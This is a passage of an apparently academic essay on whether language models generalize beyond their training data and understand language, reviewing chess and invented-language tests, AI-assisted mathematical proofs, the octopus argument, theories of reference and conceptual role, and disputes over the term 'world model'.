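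They present this as an existence argument. A few exact translations are enough to refute the claim that surface patterns explain everything language models do, but not the claim that surface patterns explain most of it. The translations also don't show how often a model would follow another strange rule. The failures are hard to interpret too, because a model that wrote the wrong symbols may never have worked out the rule, or may have worked it out and then failed to write such unfamiliar text.

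The exact translations came from a model with a lot of training beyond next-token prediction. Llama, the model in the study closest to a pure predictor, gave the weakest results. On the easier translation task, its answers were closer to the correct translations than random strings were, but it might have achieved that by copying a few endings from the prompt. The study is therefore much weaker evidence against the surface-statistics claim when the claim is only about networks that have only been pretrained than when it is about chatbots.

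### Small changes to familiar problems

If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters, because Alice is a sister too. Anyone who sees why can solve the problem with any other numbers. *Absurd World* describes a benchmark built on problems like this, on which leading models could fail completely when only the numbers changed. Other studies it reviews found that a single irrelevant clause can sharply reduce accuracy, and that reasoning models don't use the same method consistently across nearly identical problems. Letting a model reason for longer can also make it less accurate.

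Many of these results are about models that are now old, so the exact scores matter less than how to interpret a drop. Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems with familiar numbers and 60% with new ones. A sceptic can rightly emphasise the 30-point difference, which familiarity seems to explain. The other side can rightly reply that familiarity doesn't explain the 60% the model still solves, which is far more than anyone could get by guessing numbers.

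High scores on the original problems can mislead in the same way. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hide part of a benchmark question and ask the model to fill it in. Leading commercial models correctly filled in missing answer options from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, far more often than chance, so they had probably seen the questions before.

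Chess lets researchers test generalization in finer steps, because databases of games show which positions are common. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained familiar positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second, they played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position in the database. For the third, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random. A chess engine measured how much each chosen move weakened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn.

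As the positions became less familiar, all the models played worse and proposed illegal moves much more often. Models with little or no written reasoning did no better on the scattered positions than a program that picks legal moves at random. Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence because the rules are the same in every position.

That is a real failure, but two features of the test may make it look worse than it is. The first is that an illegal move loses the maximum of 1,000 points, and the random program never makes one. A model could therefore choose sensible moves much of the time and still score no better than random. For example, if random legal moves lose 400 points on average, a model whose legal moves lose only 200 would also average a loss of 400 if a quarter of its moves were illegal (0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 1,000).

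The other is that the same rules can be harder to follow in a scattered position. The player to move may be in check, which makes most moves illegal, and check is rare in common opening positions. A model might also misread the unusual string of letters and numbers that describes the board, and then apply the rules correctly to the wrong position. Millière and Buckner warn more generally that poor performance can have causes that have little to do with the ability under test.

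Pleiss and colleagues ran the Claude and Gemini models at their lowest reasoning settings. GPT-5 did better with more reasoning, though each extra token helped relatively less where familiar material was scarce. Similarly, models in the invented-language study did worst where the answers looked least like English. So the two studies conflict much less than their titles suggest. In both, some models get some things right on unfamiliar material, but they do worse as the material becomes less familiar.

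### Outside which distribution?

Researchers usually call such cases "out of distribution", and the phrase causes some of the disagreement. Pleiss and colleagues formally define generalization as accuracy on a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. Taken literally, that includes a test that only changes the proportions of problems from the training data. Their own test is far stricter, because they built positions to resemble known games as little as possible.

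Suppose a network was trained on thousands of sums of numbers with up to five digits, but not on 48,392 + 17,465. Millière and Buckner would call solving this sum interpolation, which means working in a region that the training data cover well "under an appropriate notion of similarity". They contrast it with extrapolation, where the data give little or no support.

Adding two ten-digit numbers is extrapolation for the network if similarity depends on the length of the numbers. It is closer to interpolation if similarity depends on the steps involved, because the network's training included adding single columns and carrying the one. Two researchers could agree that the network gets 80% of these sums right and still disagree about whether it "generalizes out of distribution", and that part of their dispute would be verbal.

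If people choose the notion of similarity after seeing the result, a sceptic can describe every success as interpolation between examples at some level of abstraction, and an enthusiast can count any sentence that nobody has written before as generalization. They can avoid this by saying in advance how the test problems will differ from the training data. The recipe for the chess positions is a good example.

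The word "gap" has a similar problem. Pleiss and colleagues divide a model's loss on unfamiliar positions by its loss on familiar ones, so a ratio near 1 means the model generalizes well. A model that loses 30 points on familiar positions and 300 on unfamiliar ones has a ratio of 10. If its successor loses 10 and 150, the ratio rises to 15, although the successor plays both kinds of position better. Whether the successor "generalizes worse" depends on whether we judge generalization by the ratio or by how well it plays unfamiliar positions.

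### What the mathematical results add

A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, because no training text contains it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes an early case, in which an unnamed internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier. People had to rewrite the proof to make it clear. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who helped OpenAI verify the proof, called the result the only interesting one that AI had so far produced autonomously.

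A much bigger result followed in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

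A few days after the first version appeared, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The problem is to connect every point in a network while keeping the total weight of the links as low as possible, for example to link a set of towns with the least cable. Computer scientists had long known a method whose expected running time grows in proportion to the number of possible links, but it relies on random choices. The new algorithm's running time grows at the same rate without random choices.

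Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean then checked the proof. For the spanning tree algorithm, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes the three researchers as saying that these ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The researchers verified the algorithm, simplified it and explained it clearly.

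A sceptic could give most of the credit to search and checking. If a model's attempts at some step are right only 1% of the time, and a checker reliably rejects the wrong ones, 500 independent attempts have about a 99% chance of including a correct one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). A correct proof therefore doesn't show that the model reasons reliably, because the system can produce one even when nearly all of the model's attempts are wrong.

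But a checker can only accept or reject steps, so a person or program has to propose them. If a proof has 50 steps and 100 options at each, a program that picked at random and learned only at the end whether the whole proof was valid would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. The model must suggest good steps often enough to find a proof, on a problem whose solution it has never seen. Neither people nor checkers seem to have supplied most of those steps in November.

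This counts strongly against some older arguments. According to Kempt and Lavie, Felin and Holweg argued in 2024 that language models lack causal expectations about the world and therefore can't achieve strict deduction. A proof in Lean is about as strict as deduction gets, so the claim that language models can't produce strict deductions is false. Felin and Holweg could still say that the checker, not the model, guarantees the proof's validity, and their point about causal expectations in the physical world doesn't depend on mathematics.

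In 2023 Marcus thought language models lacked whatever would let a system answer new kinds of question. The November results refute this for today's systems if "new" means that nobody knew the answer. They don't refute it if "new" means a kind of task the system has never practised, because developers train their models heavily on mathematics and the literature on the Riemann hypothesis is enormous. Marcus's examples, such as planning a journey across an invented map, fit the second meaning better.

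In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in September that the mathematical results AI companies had announced over the summer turned out to be less novel than they looked once experts examined them. They wrote this two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so we can't simply extend their verdict to it. "Novel" is also ambiguous in the same way as "out of distribution". A proof may combine known techniques in a way no one had managed before, and whether it counts as novel depends on whether we mean the techniques or the combination.

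The results share another limitation with the exact translations. Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom say how many others the models attempted. Ten solutions would suggest a much more general ability if they came from 20 attempts than if they came from 20,000. We know that these systems can solve some problems that defeated experts for decades, but not what proportion of such problems they can solve.

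### Which system is the "language model"?

The 2021 parrot paper was about networks that learn to predict text, but the term "language model" now covers much more. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" sometimes for systems that handle only language and sometimes for any large transformer that processes text, code, images or commands to other programs. It also describes the "harness", the code around a model that builds its prompts, tracks its progress and runs tools for it.

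Chalmers's subscripts can separate three senses of "language model" here. Language model₁ is a network trained only to predict text, language model₂ is the same network after further training on human preferences and checkable problems, and language model₃ is that network together with its harness and tools. Someone who cites the Riemann hypothesis against the 2021 paper is using a success that language model₃ achieved with a mathematician's help to refute a claim about language model₁. In late 2026, the claim that "language models can't reason about anything new" may be true of language model₁, but few people now use such a system on its own.

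Kempt and Lavie, who reject the parrot metaphor only for reasoning models, draw the line between the first two. Their argument relies on the written steps contributing to the answer, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes evidence that they often don't. When researchers removed half of the steps, a model's performance hardly suffered. So the written steps may be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. The answer can still be correct, but it remains unclear whether the same method would work on an unfamiliar problem.

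Once people say which system they mean, they can measure how much each part contributes. Researchers could give the same new problems to a pretrained network before and after further training, with and without tools, and with and without a proof checker. If the network could already solve many of them before further training, given enough attempts, most of the ability would come from predicting text. If it almost never could, defenders of next-token prediction would have to attribute more of the ability to later training.

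### Tasks with no answer key

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a program can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

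Such a gap could have at least two causes, with different implications for generalization. Checkers may help when a model is used, by rejecting its bad attempts. The model could then be as unreliable at proving theorems as at planning a city's transport, but users would see only its failures at planning. Alternatively, checkers may help during training, because developers can reward a model for millions of correct solutions in mathematics and code but have no comparable way to reward a good transport plan. In that case the model really is better at mathematics, and its skill has not carried over to planning.

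An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving new problems to a model that learned mathematics with the help of automatic checking, and accepting only its first answer. If it does nearly as well as before, training produced a procedure that is reliable on new mathematics. If its accuracy falls sharply, much of the success came from filtering. Neither result would show how far the procedure extends beyond mathematics, which is harder to test because experts often disagree about what makes a good answer to an open-ended problem.

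The two camps can make different predictions. If training produces widely applicable procedures, the gap should narrow as models improve, even in fields where nobody can supply automatic rewards. If models mostly stay close to what they have practised, progress in those fields should depend on developers finding ways to train for each one.

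## The remaining disagreement about understanding

Even if researchers settled every question about how far language models generalize, and both camps accepted the answers, some people would still say that the models understand language and others would deny it. Chalmers's method can show what they would be disagreeing about.

"Understanding" covers several things, and it is possible to have some without the others. Most English speakers can refer to elms, though many couldn't tell an elm from a beech. A student may use a formula correctly in every exercise without knowing why it holds. A tourist with a phrasebook can ask for the station, and mean it, without knowing which of the French words means "station". So instead of asking whether a system understands, we can ask whether it refers to things, whether it knows how words relate to one another, whether it grasps explanations, and whether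 it means anything by what it says. Some people would add that understanding requires conscious experience.

### The octopus argument

The best-known argument that text alone cannot produce understanding comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs, each joining an expression from E to a communicative intent from I. Listeners work out the intent with the help of the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. "It's cold in here" is always about temperature, but a guest may say it to get somebody to shut a window. The argument then has four premises and a conclusion:

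1. The meaning of an expression is its link to communicative intents, which are about things outside language.
2. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it.
3. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
4. Expressions alone don't carry enough information for a learner to work out what they are linked to.
5. So a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning and does not understand language.

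The octopus that taps the islanders' cable illustrates the premise about information. It can keep up small talk, which only has to be coherent. When one islander describes a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply has often followed similar messages. She accepts the reply only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus would have no idea what she meant. When they tried the question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

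*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that the conclusion follows from the definition of understanding. This is only partly right. The first two premises only define Bender and Koller's terms, but the other two make claims that could be false.

The claim about training data is true of fewer systems now than in 2020. Bender and Koller exempt systems that also learn from other kinds of data, such as photographs paired with text or conversations labeled as successful or unsuccessful. Their argument therefore doesn't directly cover a chatbot trained on images and on people's ratings of its answers.

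The claim about information is harder to assess. Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from all the Java programs on GitHub and then has to run one. They say it would fail, because the code doesn't show what the programs do when they run. Colleagues pointed out that some code does show this, since programmers publish unit tests, which list inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller concede this, but reply that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise the tests. Ordinary prose contains something similar. A novelist may write that a guest complained of the cold in the hope that somebody would shut the window. This pairs an expression with an intent, though it describes the intent in words too.

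Bender and Koller also predicted that more text wouldn't help the octopus go on sounding sensible, because people always find new things to talk about and it would have to memorize infinitely many replies. They ignore the possibility that it learns general procedures, and their prediction now looks wrong, since current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender can correctly answer that these chatbots learned from more than text, but then their success or failure no longer tests the argument.

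Bender and Koller also discuss programs that learned to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any translated examples. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, draws the opposite lesson from the same line of research. Søgaard argues that because people can extract a bilingual dictionary from language models without translated examples, the models must have learned more than how words relate to other words. The two sides could draw these different lessons even if they agreed completely about how well the programs translate.

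### Reference through a word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the training data are more than bare expressions, because the words in them have histories that connect them to what they refer to. In their example, Luke reads a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts it to a friend. Luke has said something false about Peano, although the only thing he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel. His word refers to Peano because earlier speakers used the name for Peano and others learned it from them, in a chain that eventually reached Luke. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their pattern would refer to nobody, because it would have no such history.

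A language model trained on Luke's sentence receives a word with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that this history makes the model's own word refer. The model might also have to belong to the community of speakers, or have a minimal intention to use words as that community does. Small children have this intention without being able to describe it, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have it too.

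This reply conflicts with the octopus argument much less than it seems, because Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words in a model's output refer, while Bender and Koller ask what a learner can get from text. Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke could not have picked him out of a crowd. Likewise, the octopus might send a message that refers to coconuts and still be unable to find one.

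Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen more directly in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a speaker must intend to use a word as others do for it to have its usual meaning. They quote Saul Kripke's point that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment also depends on the speaker's intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that language models' sentences are meaningless because the models have no such intentions, and that readers only treat the sentences as meaningful.

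Hattiangadi and Schoubye are wrong to say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The network starts with the same vector, but later layers adjust it to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on the BERT network in which an ambiguous word's vectors formed separate clusters for its different senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this and still deny that these clusters are intentions.

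Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) try to explain how a language model's output could have meaning without the model having intentions. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain their view, a photocopy of a book has meaning although the photocopier intends nothing, because the copy inherits the author's meaning. A language model copies words rather than whole texts, but it combines them in ways that are sensitive to whether people could understand the result, so its new sentences can also inherit meaning. This explanation works less well for a name the model has invented, because there is no human use from which the name could inherit its meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that Lederman and Mahowald think some kinds of output could be meaningful only if the models were genuine speakers.

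Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a language, English*, that has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If its speakers had produced the same training text, the model would have the same weights. They therefore argue that the model responds to patterns in the text that usually accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

### Picking things out

One factual question about reference is whether a system that has learned only from text could match its words to things once it has some contact with them.

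Suppose a system has learned from text that north is opposite south, east is opposite west, and the north-south line crosses the east-west line at right angles. It could assign the four words to the sides of a page in eight ways consistent with this, since it has four choices for north and then two for east. If somebody shows it which sides are north and east, only one arrangement is left, so two examples are enough to fix all four words.

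Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick ran a similar experiment on GPT-3, which had learned only from text. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Patel and Pavlick gave it grids of 0s with a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. After examples of only northerly and easterly directions, GPT-3 could label southerly and westerly positions, even on rotated grids where the usual labels would have been wrong. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies a related finding to the octopus. Simple linear functions can closely align vectors learned from text with vectors learned separately from images, which suggests that text carries much information about how things look.

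Bender and Koller could accept all of this, since they allow that examples linking words to things can teach meaning. The remaining factual disagreement is about how many such examples a text-trained system needs. For the octopus, the question is how many island objects somebody would have to show it and name before it could find a coconut by itself.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts. They reject the premise that meaning has to link words to things. "Justice" means something although nobody can point to justice, and so does "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. Similarly, what makes something a postage stamp is its relation to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", not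 its appearance. A country could issue stamps made of glass or sell stamps that exist only online, and we would still call them stamps because people pay for them to get letters delivered.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of that role. In their account, the octopus knows some of what "coconut" means but not, for example, what a coconut looks like. People are often in the same position. They knew a lot about water before anyone discovered its chemical composition.

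How much of a word's role a model has mastered is a factual question. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that theories of this kind traditionally require a thinker to be sensitive to what follows from what and to how concepts combine, as well as to know which words are similar. A model that links "stamp" with "letter" but can't work out that a letter without one may not arrive has learned only a small part of that word's role. Tests of generalization therefore provide direct evidence about this kind of understanding.

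Whether a conceptual role is enough for meaning is a philosophical question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that using "and" according to the rules of logic isn't enough for a model to mean "and", because other systems obey the same rules without meaning anything. Suppose an electrical circuit outputs a high voltage when both inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. The circuit computes "and" if high stands for true, but it computes "or" if low stands for true, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Adding circuits for "or" and "not" wouldn't help, since we could switch the labels throughout and the whole system would still fit the rules of logic. Something beyond the logical pattern has to determine which reading is correct. A defender of conceptual roles might reply that a whole system's behaviour can do this, for example if it acts on the sentences it marks as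 true.

### Søgaard's five positions

Søgaard sorts the literature into five positions. The positions differ over whether models grasp relations between expressions, which he calls inferential semantics, and over whether and how the models' words refer.

| Position | Do relations between expressions give a model's words meaning? | Do its words refer to things? | Defended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Bender and Koller |
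| Inference only | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes, because its internal structure matches the world's | Pavlick |
| Reference through history | Yes | Yes, because of where its words came from | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| Reference for chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

The table makes some of these authors sound more definite than they are. Mandelkern and Linzen, for example, say only that history may be enough.

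Søgaard suspects that people who hold the "syntax only" and "inference only" positions largely agree. Both accept that a model can infer from "She bought a car" that she bought a vehicle, but one side calls this ability syntax and the other calls it semantics. If two people differ only in what they call it, their dispute is merely verbal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's position isn't merely verbal in this way, because they grant for the sake of argument that a model follows the rules for "and" and still deny that its "and" means anything.

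Measurements are relevant to the choice between "inference only" and "reference through structure" because they can show how closely a model's vectors match those from images or brain recordings. But they can't show that a match amounts to reference. Søgaard himself distinguishes weak reference, to some representation of the world such as a set of image vectors, from strong reference, to the world itself, and claims empirical support only for weak reference.

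Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model already so good at conversation that training on human feedback leaves every weight unchanged. On that view, the trained copy's words would refer and the original's would not, though the two models are identical. Søgaard finds this absurd, but someone who thinks reference depends on a model's history need not. They could compare the two models to a real banknote and a perfect forgery, which match in every detail although only the real one is money.

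Søgaard also thinks that history alone is too permissive. In his example, two models learn from the sentence "Benny slams the door". One comes to predict "door" from "slams", while the other predicts it from "Benny". The first has plainly learned something better, although the two models' words have the same history. This is a good reason to deny that history gives a model competence, but a weaker reason to deny that it gives the model's words reference, since Luke's word refers too. Søgaard proposes a sixth position, that both structure and history can give words reference, with structure suited to colour words and history to names.

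No probe could settle some of these disagreements, because people can agree on every weight and activation in a network and still disagree about what its words mean. Mandelkern and Linzen retell a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes contain another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both write exactly the same things. If we train one network on each planet's text from that time, with the same starting weights and the text in the same order, the two networks will be identical. If history fixes reference, "water" refers to H₂O in one network's output and to XYZ in the other's. If meaning is mainly conceptual role, the word means much the same in both. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say it means nothing in either.

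The parties can also agree about which liquid people on each planet drank. Chalmers would ask what they want meaning to do. A word's role helps explain what a network writes next. The word's history helps determine which reports count as false. A speaker's intention makes it reasonable to ask what they meant. If the parties accept all three points and still disagree about whether role, history or intention is "meaning", their dispute looks merely verbal, unless meaning is a bedrock concept.

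### A computer made of dominoes

Defenders of world models often suggest that a system with a good enough world model would understand what it models. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model, in the usual sense of a record of objects, their states and the rules by which they change, falls short of human understanding. They do not claim that AI systems can't understand things.

Their clearest example comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that stand up again shortly after they fall. An operator enters a number by lining up that many dominoes, and the falling dominoes then test it for divisors. A row called the divisor stretch falls if the machine finds one, and a different row falls if it finds none.

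When the operator enters 641, the divisor stretch stays up. A system that tracks every domino can be used to explain that the stretch's first domino didn't fall because no neighbouring domino hit it, and to trace the reason for that through earlier dominoes back to the start. This explanation is true, but a better one is that 641 is prime. The machine could have found a divisor only up to 25, since 26 × 26 is more than 641, and none of the primes up to 25 divides 641.

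Gupta and Pruthi say that no amount of state tracking would reveal that the domino machine tests whether a number is prime. A person who knows this can predict that the row will fall for 642, which is even, and stay up for 643, which is prime, without following a single domino. They can also predict the result if someone rebuilds the machine out of water pipes. A system that only simulates dominoes has to run each case and can't predict what the pipes would do.

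A defender of world models can reply that "641 is prime" could itself be a state in the model. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if any abstraction can count as a state, the defender can rescue the theory from every failure by adding another state. They think the defender would then be putting understanding into the states and claiming to have explained it.

That is a fair complaint about states that somebody adds after the fact, but researchers can name an abstract state in advance and look for it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition allows M to be any understandable function of the world, which includes whether the input number is prime. We could train a probe for primality on a network that observes the machine, then edit that state and see whether the network's predictions about the rows change. So whether "a world model is enough for understanding" depends heavily on what people let a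 world model contain, but it is a question of fact whether a given network has found the explanation and uses it.

The same is true of their example about proofs. Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in the order they do, and not only that each step is valid. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step of a long proof, and nobody would say that it understands the proof. But Gupta and Pruthi use the philosopher Jeremy Avigad's list of abilities that go with understanding a proof, such as picking out the key step and giving an overview of the strategy. People can test a language model for these abilities, although experts may disagree about how good its answers are.

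### Representing the world and meaning something

Goldstein and Levinstein separate the question of whether a model's text means anything from the question of whether the model has mental states. Arguments that compare language models to parrots often conflate the two. For example, someone who speaks no French but pronounces a French sentence has a mind, whether or not the sentence means anything when they say it.

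They argue that language models have internal states that represent the world. To the conditions of information, use and function, they add a match in structure and a role in something like ordinary reasoning, and they argue that the models meet all five. Besides Othello-GPT, they cite a small network that learned to add numbers by moving around a circle, like the hand of a clock. The network first memorized its training examples and did badly on new ones, and it learned the general method only after much more training.

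They also cite an experiment on what GPT-4 would call a mop. People care about both an object's physical structure and what its maker intended, but the intention should matter little once the structure is fully described. GPT-4's judgements followed a similar pattern. The experimenters did not conclude that GPT-4 had a causal model of mops, since they saw only its answers.

The case is strong for particular networks and tasks. It is weaker for Goldstein and Levinstein's claim that the map in Llama-2 goes beyond statistical associations, because word vectors and article vectors can reproduce much of that map. They say they have no strong view about the octopus. It carries information about the catapult, but we would need to know more about its internal states to say whether it represents one.

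They also leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. Rewording a question slightly can change a model's behaviour a lot, which makes it hard to credit the model with stable goals. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goals, or perhaps one goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. More experiments could help decide this.

Intentions to communicate raise both kinds of question. Piantadosi and Hill distinguish two senses of the term. A system may produce a sentence because of an internal state with the corresponding content, or it may choose the sentence for what it will achieve. Researchers can look for either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of intention is surprisingly close to the first. They hold that a speaker implicitly intends to say that something is so if her thinking so explains what she says.

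In the experiment that swapped "Texas" for "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an internal state explained the model's answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably deny that this state was a thought about California, because they believe models store only statistics about tokens. Their dispute with Goldstein and Levinstein is therefore partly about what the networks contain and partly about what a state must do to count as being about California. Fenoglio's requirement that a speaker be answerable to other people is a separate issue, because no fact about the network's states could satisfy it.

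### Is any of this bedrock?

If "meaning", "intention" or "experience" is a bedrock concept, the method of elimination could wrongly classify a real disagreement about a language model as verbal.

There is some reason to treat meaning this way. Some philosophers hold that representation is primitive, so that nothing more basic explains it. Goldstein and Levinstein set these views aside because it is hard to say whether an AI system would have such a property. Meaning also seems to involve correctness. If "Peano" refers to Peano, applying the name to Gödel is a mistake, and calling it a mistake may involve some kind of "ought", which is on Chalmers's list of candidates. Gupta and Pruthi decline to define "understanding", partly because definitions must eventually rely on undefined terms. But "understanding" need not be one of those terms.

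The case against is stronger, at least for the people in this dispute. Bender and Koller explain meaning by intents, Piantadosi and Hill by relations between concepts, and Mandelkern and Linzen explain reference by a word's history. People who can explain a concept this far in other terms have not obviously reached bedrock. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) compare two kinds of zombie. Philosophers sometimes imagine one that behaves just like a person but has no experiences, which makes sense only if experience isn't needed to produce that behaviour. A "semantic zombie", which does everything a speaker does but represents nothing, is harder to imagine because people usually posit representations to explain behaviour.

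Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain intention by what a thought causes, so on their account it is not bedrock. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that someone might hold that intending requires consciousness. For that person, a dispute about intention would be as basic as one about experience.

The best candidate for a remaining disagreement is experience. If someone uses "understand" to mean consciously grasping what a sentence is about, they could still disagree with an opponent even if the two agreed on every measurement, though followers of Dennett would deny this.

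Few of the arguments that language models are parrots rest on claims about consciousness. Bender and Koller allow that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text paired with photographs or other data. Adding photographs to a training set would not obviously make a system conscious, so the kind of understanding they have in mind doesn't seem to require consciousness.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment that can help people tell which kind of dispute they are having. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to use it and writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that his words refer to things. Suppose a language model, connected to the same kind of screen,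 sends the same messages. Someone who thinks that Izzy understands them and the model does not can't argue that the model lacks contact with the world beyond text, because Izzy lacks it too. They might say that the model's internal states are too different from Izzy's, which researchers could investigate. If they would deny that the model understands even if its states turned out to be very similar to Izzy's, they probably think understanding requires conscious experience.

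## Whether it matters which definition is adopted

Two researchers can know that they use "world model" differently and still argue over how people ought to use it. Cohnitz would not say they are talking past each other, because he thinks people can't do that knowingly. The argument can also be worth having. Chalmers recalls the Monty Python sketch in which a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is only getting contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what counts as an "argument". Similarly, if a company orders a warehouse robot "with a world model", whether it gets what it paid for could depend on what counts as a "world model".

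### Arguing for a word by using it

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) describe two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who taste the same chili. Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each may be right by their own threshold for "spicy". But in a shared kitchen, cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls the dish spicy, so Oscar and Callie really disagree about which threshold to use.

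Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers argue for a way of using a word by using it that way, usually without discussing the word itself. A visitor who asks what counts as "tall" in a foreign country is instead asking about a local standard that already exists.

Their other main example comes from sports radio, where callers argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast the horse was. Plunkett and Sundell distinguish what the callers disagree about from why they care. The callers disagree about how to use "athlete", and they may care because they disagree about whether horses deserve that sort of honour. Similarly, a couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to buy a car, but the argument is still about Subarus.

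People can negotiate over what a word should mean without realising it, so an observer can too easily redescribe almost any argument as a negotiation of this kind. One rough check is to offer the speaker a different word for the same measurements. If the speaker still objects, they are disputing something other than how the word is used.

### Who is negotiating?

Gurnee and Tegmark nearly ran this check on Marcus when they toned down their abstract, but the new wording would not have satisfied him. Marcus ended his 2023 reply by arguing that safety will not come from systems that use correlation in place of "factual, structured, interrogable" representations of the world. This prediction about what engineers have to build could turn out false whatever anyone calls the map in Llama-2.

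Some of Marcus's later statements look more like negotiation over what "world model" should mean. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he complains that language models can't build and maintain "adequate, interpretable, dynamically updated models of the world", a standard that no static map could meet. In Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025), he explains the difference between the two as if they were rival kinds of system. Anyone who learns the terms that way will find the claim that language models contain world models close to a contradiction.

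Marketplace also lists Yann LeCun, the former head of Meta's AI research, and Fei-Fei Li among the people developing world models. This is weak evidence that LeCun is negotiating over how the term should be used, because an engineer can call a project a world model without denying that other projects are world models too.

Bender openly negotiates over which words to use for AI systems. A paper she wrote with Nanna Inie and Peter Zukerman (cited in LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni 2026, *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*) recommends replacing human-sounding names for these systems with names that reflect how they work. But she also makes claims whose truth doesn't depend on the choice of words, such as the prediction that the octopus would fail when the bear appeared.

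The 2026 survey *Agentic World Modeling* is the clearest example of a world-model paper that explicitly recommends that the field adopt its classification. It argues that research communities judge world models by different standards, so the progress they report can't be compared. It proposes judging world models by the quality of the decisions they make possible.

### Does one definition fit better than the others?

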